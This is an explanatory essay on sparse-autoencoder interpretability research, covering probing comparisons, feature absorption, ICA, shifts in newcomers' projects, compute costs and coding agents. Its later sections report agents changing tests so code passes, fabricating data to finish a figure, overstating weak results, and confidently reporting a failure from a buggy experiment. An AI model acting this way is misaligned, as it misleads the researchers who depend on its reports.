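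Probes on dictionary features did not consistently beat ordinary methods. The team's earlier post was more optimistic, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls the new results "substantially more negative". It also warns, as Karvonen and colleagues had, that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for usefulness.

Besides measuring classification accuracy, Kantamneni and colleagues tried using dictionary features to spot spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets. The features seemed promising at first, but the team then got similar results with simple methods that used no dictionary. They say they "cannot discount SAEs' utility on other tasks".

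Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on a safety task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better than SAE features, even though a good concept feature should respond to the intent however it is phrased. The probes also need little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research "for the moment".

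The two studies aren't fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But many of the DeepMind researchers had built Gemma Scope, so they were reporting unfavorable results about a method they had put a lot of work into.

DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. Early that year it had lowered the priority of research into the method itself, but it could train dictionaries for Gemma 3 without reversing that decision. The team hoped that others would find the suite useful, including for tracing circuits. The probing results are little evidence of how well it serves that purpose, because a probe can show that an activation contains information about Texas but doesn't identify the other parts of a circuit.

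### What a readable feature can hide

A feature may have a clear label and convincing examples and still mislead users about the model. One reason is that a concept may be split across several features, as happened with base64 in Bricken and colleagues' wider dictionaries. A user who ablates only one of those features may see little change.

Feature absorption happens when a specific feature, such as one for "snake", takes over representing the initial S from the general feature for words beginning with S. It is harder to notice because the general feature's exceptions follow no rule. In Karvonen and colleagues' illustration, the general feature is active on 95% of words beginning with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5%.

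SAEBench measures this with a probe for each first letter. The probe's direction p shows how strongly the activation itself represents the letter, and the test compares the main letter features with any others that contribute along p:

Absorption = absorbed part / (absorbed part + main part)

Each part is a sum of fᵢ(dᵢ · p) over the relevant features. Suppose the activation for "snake" has a component of 4 along the direction for S. If the main S feature supplies 1 of this and a "snake" feature supplies 3, the absorption score is 3/4. Someone who relied on the S feature would conclude that the model barely represents the S in "snake", although the activation clearly contains that information. The benchmark averages the score over all words whose first letter the probe gets right.

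A dictionary also depends partly on chance, because training starts from random weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Jørgensen and Hansen cite the finding as a warning that a dictionary isn't guaranteed to list everything the model represents. On SynthSAEBench, five runs with different seeds gave nearly identical quality scores for most designs, but dictionaries with the same score can still contain different features. A researcher who finds a surprising feature should check whether it reappears in a second dictionary before building an explanation on it.

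A network that has learned nothing can also yield readable features, according to the 2025 paper *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Bricken and colleagues' test with shuffled weights seems to contradict this, but they too found readable single-token features, which may reconcile the two results. Even a random network receives different inputs for different words and passes some of that difference on. A dictionary can recover that difference, and a label such as "the word 'stop'" will then score highly.

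A good readability score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. To test whether it does, researchers can train a second dictionary on a copy of the model with random weights and compare the two dictionaries. For new designs, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends a related control, training versions with the encoder or decoder frozen or nearly frozen. If a frozen version scores about as well as the fully trained one, the score doesn't show that training found meaningful features.

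### ICA Lens

The methods compared with dictionaries so far need labels or a concept named in advance. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) compare dictionaries with independent component analysis (ICA), a much older method that also finds directions without labels. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) had tested ICA and found dictionary features clearly easier to interpret. Liu and Han think Cunningham and colleagues underestimated ICA because they used standard software that works poorly with language models.

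ICA looks for directions along which the activations don't follow a bell curve. Along a random direction, many unrelated influences add up and the values look roughly normal. Along a direction that represents something specific, most tokens should have values near zero and a few should have large ones. One measure of this is excess kurtosis, where z is the activation's value along the direction and z̄ is its average:

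κ = mean[(z − z̄)⁴] / (mean[(z − z̄)²])² − 3

A normal distribution has an excess kurtosis of 0. A direction with the value 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95. Dictionary features also have high kurtosis, although nobody trains for it, and this gave Liu and Han the idea of searching directly for directions with high kurtosis.

Liu and Han's program first scales every activation to length 1, so that a few huge ones can't dominate. It then subtracts the average and rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and vary equally. Finally, it rotates the axes until the values along each one are as far from a normal distribution as possible. The standard software rejects a whole layer if one axis keeps moving. Liu and Han accept the layer once 95% of the axes have settled, and mark the rest as unstable. On GPT-2 small, the scaling and the looser rule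 raised the number of usable layers from 2 to 10 out of 12. For layers that still fail, the program looks for fewer directions.

Independent component analysis (ICA) needs 1 million activations per layer, taken from a sample of the Pile. Gemma Scope used 4 to 16 billion for each dictionary, at least 4,000 times as many. But ICA can't find more directions than the activation has dimensions. The limit is 768 per layer in GPT-2 small, compared with 24,576 in one of Bloom's dictionaries, although the positive and negative sides of an ICA direction can have different meanings.

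Liu and Han sampled 50 directions from each of three models, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Annotators gave confident labels to 127 of the 150. A second expert then wrote new test sentences for those 127 and found that the results supported 121 of the labels and partly supported the other six. For example, one GPT-2 direction responds to talk about video games. It scored 21.5 on a sentence about fighting a dragon once "our jungler" is ready, and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about dinner guests.

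This success rate isn't comparable with the much lower rate of roughly 50% that Kim and colleagues found for a Gemma 2 9B dictionary, because they judged automatic labels, while Liu and Han's annotators wrote their own and could revise them until they fit. Liu and Han also found that the directions with the highest kurtosis tend to depend on only a word or two of context, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Because ICA selects for such directions, its results may be easier to label without being more important to the model.

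On SAEBench, ICA was competitive with public dictionaries, including Gemma Scope and Qwen Scope, at sparse probing. It beat them at targeted probe perturbation when the test allowed changes to only a small or moderate number of directions. It also outperformed principal component analysis at probing. These tests use two layers per model and concepts with existing labels, so they don't measure what a user might miss with so few directions. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a first look to help decide where a full dictionary is worth the effort.

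### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

Probes do better than dictionaries when researchers already know what to look for, but often they don't, and this is the best argument for dictionaries. To train a probe for deception, researchers have to suspect deception and collect examples of it, while a dictionary offers thousands of candidate features that nobody had to specify. AxBench similarly notes that supervised methods need concepts "to be known *a priori*". On this view, most of the tests above measure dictionaries on a task that was never their main purpose.

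Some of the evidence supports this. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found had no matching neuron. In the Dallas example, the graph showed Texas features without anyone first having to guess that Texas was an intermediate step. AxBench's detection results also suggest that the dictionary often held a good feature for a concept even when the labels led to a different one.

But the results are less encouraging in the tests closest to real discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for spurious correlations and badly made datasets, which requires noticing something nobody had labelled, and did about as well with simple baselines. Linear probes also revealed spurious correlations. In a 2025 auditing exercise, researchers had to uncover a hidden objective that others had trained into a language model, and plain semantic search was a good baseline. SHIFT removes unwanted cues from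 a classifier by ablating features, but on its standard task, classifying professions without relying on gender, deleting the gendered words also works well.

These simpler methods show that the tasks were easier than they had seemed, so a dictionary's success on them is weaker evidence that dictionaries were needed. But not all of the methods refute the argument, because deleting gendered words requires already knowing that gender is the problem, and searching requires a query.

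ICA is a more direct challenge, since it also works without labels and needs far less compute. It probably falls short on rare concepts. The "drift" feature on Neuronpedia is active on 0.004% of tokens, so it would appear only about 40 times in a sample of 1 million activations, and ICA would have only a few thousand components to cover every concept. A wide dictionary has more features and is trained on far more text. None of these studies applied both methods to the same unfamiliar model for the same number of hours and compared the real, previously unknown concepts each one found.

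Discovery and detection can also be separate steps. A researcher can use a dictionary to notice a possible concept, then collect labelled examples of it and train a probe to detect it. If absorption caused the dictionary feature to miss some cases, the labelled examples can include them.

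## What newcomers' projects studied before and after the tools appeared

Trainees were already building dictionaries before the free tools existed, and some did so to study circuits. SAELens and the new version of Neuronpedia appeared in spring 2024 and Gemma Scope followed that summer, just as dictionaries came to fill the project lists. This timing suggests that the tools drew beginners away from circuits and towards dictionary features, but the earlier projects make that less certain.

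### Lists of project ideas

Over the winter of 2022–23, Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* offered beginners nine posts of problems, one per topic. Only two topics are about finding circuits in language models. The other seven are algorithmic tasks (such as modular addition), superposition, training dynamics, research techniques, image models, reinforcement learning, and the features that language models learn.

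Beginners could already study features, but they had to look for them in neurons. In one suggested problem, the reader browses Neuroscope, picks a middle-layer neuron that seems to represent a complex concept, and tests it on new text. People now do much the same with dictionary features on Neuronpedia. The introduction to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends TransformerLens for the research and grades the problems by difficulty. The easiest should take a beginner between a few days and two weeks. Nanda later pointed out that the posts, which came out well before the papers of autumn 2023, don't discuss sparse autoencoders.

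By July 2024 the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, considered Nanda's list out of date. *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas* (Sharkey, 2024) presents the ideas that the team had no time to pursue. It contains 46 ideas, counting one for each entry with a proposer's name. Of these, 23 are in the section on sparse dictionary learning, and seven in other sections apply dictionaries to, for example, a speech recognition model, an image classifier or a model with a hidden backdoor. In total, 30 of the 46 ideas (65%) involve sparse dictionaries.

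These ideas show what five specialists wanted others to work on, and beginners may have chosen differently. But Nanda agreed that his own list was out of date. A day after Apollo's came out, he added a note that he no longer recommended his as a reliable source of problems. He gave sparse autoencoders as an example of what it lacked, and considered them one of the more interesting areas.

Gemma Scope appeared twelve days after that note, so it can't explain either list. Some of Apollo Research's ideas were for tools that people later built. The team wanted someone to train and release good transcoders, write software for tracing paths through them, build a web interface (perhaps with Neuronpedia), and set up public benchmarks. Gemma Scope included a set of transcoders, and SAEBench and circuit-tracer followed in 2025. At least in these cases, researchers wanted to work with dictionaries before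 these tools existed.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) covers the field more broadly. Its 29 authors include Bloom and Nanda. Nanda recommends the review to beginners as an overview but warns them not to defer to it too much, because opinionated researchers each wrote their own sections.

### The sparse autoencoder unit in ARENA

The ARENA course gives a better idea of what beginners did, since its students work through the exercises. For its second round, ARENA based much of the interpretability chapter on Nanda's open-source material. Callum McDougall wrote a unit on sparse autoencoders for the third round. He had already revised *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)* by 20 December 2023, more than three months before the first version of SAELens.

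The early unit stayed close to theory, with students building Anthropic's toy model of superposition and training sparse autoencoders on it until they recovered all five features. In October 2024 McDougall published a much larger version of *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*. Its longest part introduces SAELens and Neuronpedia. Students load released dictionaries, rebuild the components of a feature dashboard, and look for features in the Mary and John circuit. Later parts cover transcoders, circuits of dictionary features, and training with SAELens on several models, including one that plays Othello.

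The course covered sparse autoencoders before the tools appeared, but the tools changed the exercises. In 2023, students learned how a sparse autoencoder works by training one on a toy model. A year later, students could spend most of the unit using pretrained sparse autoencoders to examine a real language model.

Even so, the course is weak evidence about what caused the wider shift, because it is designed to follow the field. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, the course's interpretability topics should be active areas of research. McDougall left out causal tracing, an influential older technique, partly because few people were still working on it.

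In January 2026, the ARENA course still taught the Mary and John circuit, in the same week as linear probes and sparse autoencoders. The call for applicants to that round includes sample material on replicating Wang and colleagues' paper. One final project ARENA suggests is applying the paper's method to other circuits or improving path patching. A beginner who followed this suggestion would have done the kind of work that sparse autoencoders had supposedly replaced.

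### Two projects that used dictionaries

Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski were trainees in the same MATS round as Bloom, in the winter of 2023–24. They tested whether sparse autoencoders work on the outputs of attention layers, first in a two-layer model and then in GPT-2 small, where they trained one for each of the 12 attention layers. Nanda suggested the project, and he and Conmy advised them.

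When a dictionary replaced a layer's real output, the model usually kept more than 80% of that layer's contribution to prediction, with about 20 or fewer features active. The trainees read the first 30 features in each layer, in checks they called shallow, and could interpret 64% to 100% of the live ones.

Several kinds of feature matched attention heads that others had found by hand. Some layer 9 features predict a name from earlier in the text, and their weights point to two of the Name Mover Heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. In layer 6, the trainees picked out 158 features that depend mostly on one induction head, a head that helps the model continue repeated sequences. Of these, 117 passed an automatic test for this behaviour on 200 examples. The trainees also tested a sample of features that depend little on the head, and none passed.

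The trainees knew which heads to expect, which made the matching features easier to spot. A feature that completes phrases like "two and a half" surprised them more, because they had expected MLP layers to handle such phrases. They used known circuits to check the features, and planned to use their dictionaries next to study circuits, hoping to find new ones. The project therefore doesn't fit a simple move from circuits to features.

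Their project needed neither SAELens nor Neuronpedia. They added Anthropic's method for reviving dead features to their training code and made their own web pages to display the results. A reader then asked Lin to put the features on Neuronpedia.

Kissane and Krzyzanowski first had to find out whether their dictionaries worked at all. By contrast, Jørgensen and Hansen's 2026 reply to AxBench relied on released material, taking its features from Gemma Scope, its tagged posts from Stack Exchange and its test from AxBench. It found that well-matched features steer better than random ones. Jørgensen and Hansen may not count as newcomers, but a newcomer could design a similar study without training anything.

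### Another change in 2025 and 2026

By September 2025 Nanda was telling beginners that incremental work on sparse autoencoders was a fad near its end. He meant papers that slightly improve the design or apply dictionaries to some task just to see what happens, including papers he had worked on. He put tracing circuits by hand in the same category. He still wanted beginners to know how to use a dictionary, though not how to train one, and recommended dictionaries for exploring a puzzling behaviour when they didn't know what to look for. He also thought there was plenty left to do with attribution graphs.

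His seven suggested starter projects reflect this, and none aims to improve sparse autoencoders themselves. In one, the beginner forms a hypothesis from an attribution graph on Neuronpedia and checks it another way, for example by changing the prompt. Two others list sparse autoencoders among several possible methods. One uses models trained to hide a secret word, and the other uses models that became broadly harmful after training on a narrow task. The remaining four cover refusals, probes for truth, and the written reasoning of models.

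Nanda had also changed his mind about probes. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective.

Trainees were moving in similar directions. MATS lists a summer 2024 project by Oscar Balcells Obeso, Andy Arditi and Javier Ferrando on detecting hallucinations with probes. They trained the probes only on labels for individual entities, yet the probes also detected wrong answers in mathematics. The project needed access to activations and labelled examples. Labelling was expensive, but labels made for one model could be used to train classifiers for others.

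MATS lists a paper on emergent misalignment among the work from its winter 2025 round, in which a model trained to write insecure code started behaving badly on unrelated subjects. Another paper, by Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and others, introduces Diff Mining, a method for finding what fine-tuning changed in a model. It picks out tokens associated with the change, and found more than a third of the biases planted in a set of test models without searching for any particular one. Researchers often recommend dictionaries for this kind of open-ended search. These examples show which topics attracted trainees, but not how many chose each one.

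McDougall expanded the ARENA course on 27 February 2026. Of the eight exercise sets in *New ARENA material*, one covers attribution graphs, which students build from scratch before they use circuit-tracer. Another covers linear probes, and a third, models trained to answer questions about activations. The other five deal mainly with model behavior, including reasoning, personas and apparent resistance to shutdown, and with using AI agents to test other models. McDougall kept the sparse autoencoder exercises but split them into two units because they had become too long. ARENA taught the new material in its May and June 2026 round.

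MAIA, a student group at MIT, has made a similar choice. In its course, it recommends papers on probes and on auditing models for hidden objectives, and lists *Towards Monosemanticity* under further reading. Anthropic's circuit-tracing study of Claude is also listed there, so the organisers may be saving the longest papers for keen students.

The table compares four of these sources. An item counts as involving dictionaries if its subject or suggested methods include sparse autoencoders, transcoders or attribution graphs.

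| Source | Date | One item is | Items | Involving dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, problem list | Winter 2022–23 | A post on one topic | 9 | 0 |
| Apollo Research | July 2024 | An idea with a named proposer | 46 | 30 |
| Nanda, starter projects | September 2025 | A project with its own skills list | 7 | 3 |
| *New ARENA material* | February 2026 | An exercise set | 8 | 1 |

The shares rise and then fall, but the items aren't equivalent. A topic in Nanda's first list contains many problems, while an Apollo idea may be a single experiment. The last row counts only what McDougall added to ARENA, which already had a long unit on dictionaries.

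### Motifs and replication in 2026

Two of the four community projects that Lin and colleagues presented in April 2026 depend on dictionary features. One is a page for comparing two Neuronpedia features side by side. The other is circuit-motifs by Michael Kenney, who has a background in the physical sciences and machine learning. He asked whether a method from systems biology could reveal structure in attribution graphs.

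A network motif is a small pattern of connections that appears more often than it would by chance. In one well-known motif, A influences C both directly and through B. The Dallas graph contains an example, because "Dallas" raises the score of "Austin" both directly and through the Texas features. Kenney's program loads any graph in Neuronpedia's format and looks for such patterns, so he didn't have to train transcoders or write his own tracing software. Its counts can miss some patterns, because pruning removes connections from the graphs and an error node can hide a step.

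Zach Goldfine was learning interpretability from the ARENA curriculum when he built MechInterp-Replication, which helps people repeat published experiments on other models. The user asks a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, to replicate a paper on a chosen model and submit the results. The suggested first task is a study of how activations differ between true and false statements, using a model small enough to run on a MacBook. Goldfine's first attempt was a draft replication of Anthropic's work on emotion concepts, across six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

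Goldfine's program doesn't depend on dictionaries. Beginners may still learn a lot from a replication, but they have to check work they didn't do themselves. Lin and colleagues want to see how these replications compare with ones that people do by hand or with some AI assistance. McDougall warns that coding agents are good at first drafts but may later change a test so that their code passes. Some of the new ARENA exercises therefore show students experiments that fail and ask them to work out why.

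### Why the topics changed

Anthropic's results explain the start of the shift better than the tools do. Kissane and Krzyzanowski's project, McDougall's first unit and Bloom's dictionaries all followed *Towards Monosemanticity* within a few months, before SAELens came out. The expansion during 2024 is harder to explain because Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet in May, a month after SAELens came out and two months before Apollo's list. Either those results or SAELens could have encouraged more people to work on dictionaries.

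Mentors probably influenced newcomers' choice of projects too. Nanda advised both Bloom and the attention project, and he described sparse autoencoders as his team's current focus in a talk called *Mechanistic Interpretability*. The three guest speakers in ARENA's interpretability week in January 2026, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, all worked on Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Some of the same people wrote the project lists, taught the course and helped build Gemma Scope, so it is hard to separate the influence of mentors from that of tools. *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals* names the project ideas and teaching material from Nanda, McDougall and others as a key reason for the field's popularity.

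In the second change, in 2025 and 2026, advice and teaching moved towards other topics even as Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen Scope made dictionaries more plentiful. This is evidence that newcomers don't simply study whatever the tools make easy. The disappointing comparisons with probes and prompting are a more likely reason for this shift. Attribution graphs fit the tool explanation better, because they entered the teaching material after circuit-tracer had made them easy to produce.

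Nanda says hand-traced circuits declined because the easy discoveries had run out. Researchers had shown many times that they could find the heads behind a behaviour, but the heads often had no clear meaning, so it was unclear what to do next. Another such circuit is harder to publish as a result, but tracing one is just as useful for learning, which may be why ARENA still suggests it.

It is hard to tell how much funding contributed to the shift. When Neuronpedia relaunched for sparse autoencoders, it had a year of support from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks from AI. That grant paid for one of the tools, so it isn't a separate explanation for the shift. Grant records could show whether funders also preferred newcomers who proposed to study sparse autoencoders.

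The available usage figures don't show whether newcomers' project topics changed either. ARENA received about 330, 280 and 370 applications for three successive rounds, the last held in January 2026, but interpretability takes up only one of the four main taught weeks. Neuronpedia's API requests are a poor measure of how many people use it because one large study can send thousands. It would be more useful to count the projects in each MATS round by topic and by the tools they used.

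The different release dates of dictionaries would allow a better test. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 both came out in spring 2025, but Gemma 3 got its large official suite in December and Qwen3 had to wait until the following April. Let G be the share of newcomers' projects on Gemma 3 that study dictionary features, and Q the same share for Qwen3. Comparing the months before December with the months from December to April gives:

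effect of the release ≈ (G_after − G_before) − (Q_after − Q_before)

If G rose from 10% to 40% and Q from 10% to 25%, the estimated effect would be 30 minus 15, or 15 percentage points. New results from Anthropic or a change in fashion should affect both shares, so the subtraction removes most of their influence. But people who already want to study dictionaries may choose Gemma 3 because it has them, which would inflate the estimate.

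Applications to training programmes could help show whether the tools started the shift, because they record what people want to study before a mentor or the available software changes their plans. If applicants' proposals turned towards dictionary learning before the tools came out, the tools probably didn't start the shift. If the proposals stayed the same and only the finished projects changed, mentors or tools would be the more likely cause. Comparing trainees in the same round would help separate these two, because they have the same tools but different mentors.

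## Entry costs that fell and entry costs that rose

Newcomers also choose projects based on how much money and time they have. We can see how the tools changed the amounts needed by estimating them for three projects a beginner might pick: finding a circuit by hand in GPT-2 small, studying features in a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, and training a dictionary for one layer of a similar-sized model that doesn't have one.

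### Three projects priced

On 21 November 2026, Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed rental rates of $0.50 an hour for an RTX 3090 graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and $2.09 an hour for an A100 with 80 gigabytes.

Finding a circuit by hand takes little computing. A patching sweep over GPT-2 small runs the model once for each of its 144 heads. With 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens each, that is about 2.9 million tokens. Bloom's program ran the same model on 300 million tokens in 3 hours while also training a dictionary, so a sweep should take a few minutes on similar hardware. Twenty hours on an RTX 3090, enough for many sweeps, cost $10.

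Training a dictionary takes more computation. Running a language model requires about two operations per parameter per token, and a dictionary for a middle layer needs only the first half of the model. For a model with 2.6 billion parameters and 1 billion tokens of training data, this comes to about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training the dictionary itself requires about six operations per weight per token, so a 16,384-feature dictionary with 75 million weights adds 0.45 × 10¹⁸. An A100 running at 10¹⁴ operations a second, a third of its maximum, would finish in 8.5 hours at a cost of $18. Real training code may be two or three times slower.

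Showing that a dictionary is good can cost far more than training it. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin says properly testing one design change on real language models can easily cost over $1,000.

In the table, S marks a figure from a source, C a calculated one and E a rough estimate.

| | Circuit by hand, GPT-2 small | Released dictionary, Gemma 2 2B | New dictionary, one layer of a 2B model |
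|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Laptop or any rented card (E) | None on Neuronpedia (S), or a 24 GB card (C) | 24 GB card, faster on an A100 (E) |
| Storage | 0.5 GB (C) | None, or 11 GB (C) | 11 GB, or 4.6 TB with stored activations (C) |
| Rental | $10 for 20 hours (C) | Nothing, or $10 for 20 hours (C) | $18 per run, $72 for four (C) |
| First result | A few days to two weeks (S) | Minutes (E) | One or two days (E) |
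| Coding | New patching code at each step | None, or a few lines | Training settings, plus hook points for an unfamiliar model |
| Prior knowledge | Attention heads, patching, paired prompts | Features, L0, error term | The same, plus how to spot a bad training run |
| Checking | Ablations and new prompts, a few days (E) | About 4 hours of reading per steering feature (C) | The same, plus tests of the dictionary, over $1,000 to compare two designs (S) |

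The time for the hand-traced circuit is Nanda's estimate for the easiest problems on his 2022–23 list, which weren't all about circuits.

Most students could afford to rent the compute for any of these projects, but the released dictionary gives a first result soonest and with the least code and background knowledge. Checking that result takes much longer than getting it, whereas someone who finds a circuit by hand does much of the checking along the way, because each round of patching tests a hypothesis.

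### What became cheaper

Graphics cards have not become cheaper to rent. Bloom paid about $0.50 an hour for his 20-hour run in early 2024. Renting an RTX 3090 on Runpod cost the same almost three years later, though he may have used a different card. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. Beginners save money mainly because others have already done the expensive work.

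Researchers who download trained models instead of training their own save the most on circuit tracing. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B would take 210 hours on an H100, which at Runpod's prices would cost $607 on the slower version of the card and $922 on the faster one. Users of circuit-tracer can download a trained set of transcoders for free.

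Storage is also no longer an obstacle for most beginners, since a downloaded dictionary takes up 0.3 gigabytes and SAELens trains from a small buffer of activations. Storing the activations for 1 billion tokens at 16 bits would take 4.6 terabytes, which costs about $230 a month on Runpod. Regenerating them by running half the model again costs about $15, so storage saves money only for someone who plans more than 15 training runs in a month. Lieberum and colleagues found that storage was much cheaper than regenerating activations, but they were training thousands of dictionaries in Google's data centres.

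Researchers used to have to program their own dashboards. Kissane and Krzyzanowski made their own web pages for their attention features in early 2024, while a beginner can now use McDougall's code or a private copy of Neuronpedia. Generating dashboards takes little computation compared with training. Neuronpedia used 4.7 million tokens for its layer 12 dashboards, less than half a percent of the tokens in a billion-token training run.

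The cost of labelling has fallen the most. At EleutherAI's rates for Llama 3.1, labels for all 16,384 features would cost about $14, compared with about $2,200 for earlier methods. This covers only writing the labels, and a person still has to check which are right.

Users also get a first result sooner. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes its tools as needing "no setup and no GPU". Decode Research's *SAELens* loads a released dictionary with one function call, and its tutorials open in Colab, Google's hosted notebook service.

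Simpler methods have also become easier to start using. InterpKit, a program by Davide Zani that Lin and colleagues presented in April 2026, works on any Hugging Face model without a dictionary. In their example, one command builds a steering vector from the words "aquatic" and "earth", adds it at layer 8 of GPT-2, and prints the model's completion of "My favorite animal is the" with and without the vector. InterpKit is still an early test version, but if such programs mature, newcomers will have less reason to choose dictionaries for convenience alone.

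### Coding agents

In the same post, Lin and colleagues wrote that starting interpretability research is "often a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They meant that AI models can now write the code for a tool or a first experiment. They didn't break down the cost. They also saw a new problem, which is that people can't easily find or sort through all this output. Their answer was Interpretability Explorer, a map of tools, papers and replications that anyone can add to.

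Chanin's experiment shows when the claim holds. He gave Claude Opus 4.6 his SynthSAEBench test, where the true features are known, and told it to improve the score. Claude worked in a loop, choosing an idea, coding it, running it and writing a report. Overnight it raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95. A day later, with some hints from Chanin, F1 reached 0.97, the level of a supervised probe. Each training run took about 20 minutes on one graphics card, which would cost between $0.17 and $1.46 on Runpod, depending on the card. That excludes the cost of using Claude.

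One of Claude's ideas came from a 2010 paper that Chanin didn't know. It adds a second look to the encoder. The program reconstructs the activation, encodes what is missing, and adds a fraction of the result to the first sums:

z′ = z + 0.3 W_enc (x − x̂)

In the earlier example with three directions in two dimensions, the first sums were (1.5, 0, −1.5), so the encoder missed the second feature. The missing part was (0, 0.87), and encoding it gives (0, 0.75, −0.75). The new sums are (1.5, 0.23, −1.73), so the second feature is active, but much weaker than its true strength of 1.

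On real language models the method seemed to break at a setting of 0.3, and at lower settings Chanin couldn't tell its effect from noise. He needed several random seeds and sparsity levels for each comparison, and the benchmark's scores often conflicted. Finding out whether one idea works on a language model can therefore cost $1,000, while an agent can run dozens of synthetic experiments in a night for the price of a meal.

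The high score may be partly luck. A commenter whose team had automated research on probes warned that agents try so many ideas that some will succeed by chance, which is why his team had kept a separate test set. Chanin agreed that some of his own gains were probably noise. Claude also made a mistake that a beginner could easily have missed. Because of a bug, one experiment tested nothing, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. It found the bug only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running.

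Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes similar errors from several months of using agents in interpretability. When a bug blocked the results, an agent sometimes made up data to finish the figure. Agents described an F1 of 0.5 as "meaningful signal" and featured the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. They also accepted 100% accuracy caused by a programming error. The company uses a second model to review the first one's work but still names human checking as the main limit on how many experiments it can run.

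Goodfire had a striking success when its researchers gave an agent a model trained on DNA, a dictionary for the model and the genome of a common bacterium, and asked it for interesting features. The agent picked out one that marks the genes for ribosomal RNA. Goodfire and its partners had already found this feature, so they could recognise the result as correct. A newcomer can't check an unfamiliar feature that way.

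Agents also cost more the longer they work. Anthropic ran nine of them on an AI alignment problem for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The agents did far better than two researchers who had spent seven days tuning older methods. However, the task had an automatic score, as SynthSAEBench does, and most questions about what a feature means can't be scored that way.

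Of the three projects, agents probably help least with studying a released dictionary, because it needs so little code. They can save much more work on patching experiments or on adapting a training script to a new model. This may bring some beginners back to circuits, since programming was a large part of what made circuit research slow.

### What became harder

Wang and colleagues could test every attention head in GPT-2 small, so they didn't have to choose where to look. Gemma Scope users working with Gemma 2 2B have to choose from about 780 dictionaries, which span 26 layers, three sites, two widths and five sparsity levels. SAELens offers a default, but a user who wants to know whether a result depends on the choice might try three layers, two widths and three sparsity levels. They would then have to look for the matching feature in each of those 18 dictionaries, and it may not exist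 in all of them.

A published result also needs more comparisons than it did in 2023. After AxBench and the probing studies, readers will ask whether a probe or a prompt instruction would have worked as well. These baselines take very little compute, but a beginner has to learn several methods and collect labelled examples.

Benchmarks were meant to reduce this work for people who train dictionaries. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues said when they announced SAEBench that the core challenge was that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is". Chanin, who co-authored SAEBench, has since audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He repeated its tests on the same dictionary with different random seeds, compared the scores with the true answers on synthetic data, and checked whether the scores could be used to distinguish dictionaries from different stages of training.

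Two of the tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings. Chanin says nobody should use them to evaluate dictionaries. The others were noisier than researchers had assumed. This weakens some earlier comparisons, including ICA's lead over public dictionaries on targeted probe perturbation. A beginner who trains a dictionary and runs the standard benchmark once may therefore learn little about the dictionary's quality.

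Labels add to the reading, since only about half of them are likely to be good by Kim and colleagues' results.

Wide dictionaries need larger graphics cards, but renting one adds little to the cost. Gemma 2 2B and a million-feature dictionary together take up about 29 gigabytes at full precision, too much for a 24-gigabyte card such as the RTX 3090. A 48-gigabyte A40 cost $0.59 an hour on Runpod, 9 cents more than the 3090. The problem is greater for students who rely on a laptop or borrowed university machines, because they can't choose a larger card. Lin's interp-engine includes a tool that recommends the smallest suitable card for a given model and set of hook points.

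Users also have to keep up with changes to the software. SAELens went from version 1 to version 6 in 15 months. Coding agents help when old code fails with an error they can fix, but they are less likely to notice that a default setting has changed.

### A one-minute result and its checks

A beginner can get a steering result quickly, but learning whether to trust it takes much longer. Steering a model on Neuronpedia is free and takes about a minute. The user picks a model, searches the labels for "sadness", chooses a feature labelled "grief" and moves a slider. The site shows the model's ordinary reply beside the steered one. If the steered reply is gloomy, the user seems to have found the model's feature for sadness.

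The reply could be gloomy for other reasons. Strong steering in any direction can make text odd, and people easily read sadness into odd text. The feature might promote hospital vocabulary, or the chosen strength might work only on this one question. To test this, the user could steer with four directions: the feature, a random direction of the same length, the difference in means between sad and neutral texts, and a grief feature from a second dictionary. With 20 questions and six strengths, this takes 4 × 20 × 6 = 480 requests.

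Neuronpedia's *Steering* allows 240 requests an hour, so the program has to run for two hours. Reading the replies takes another four hours, at half a minute each. For comparison, the user also needs about 20 replies from the unsteered model with an instruction to write sadly, because prompting may work better than steering with any of the four directions.

Neuronpedia lets users upload their own vectors, so they can run all of these comparisons on the same site. But calculating a difference in means requires activations from the model, so the user usually has to rent or own a GPU. Someone who chose the project because it needed no hardware or code may therefore need both to find out whether the result is meaningful.

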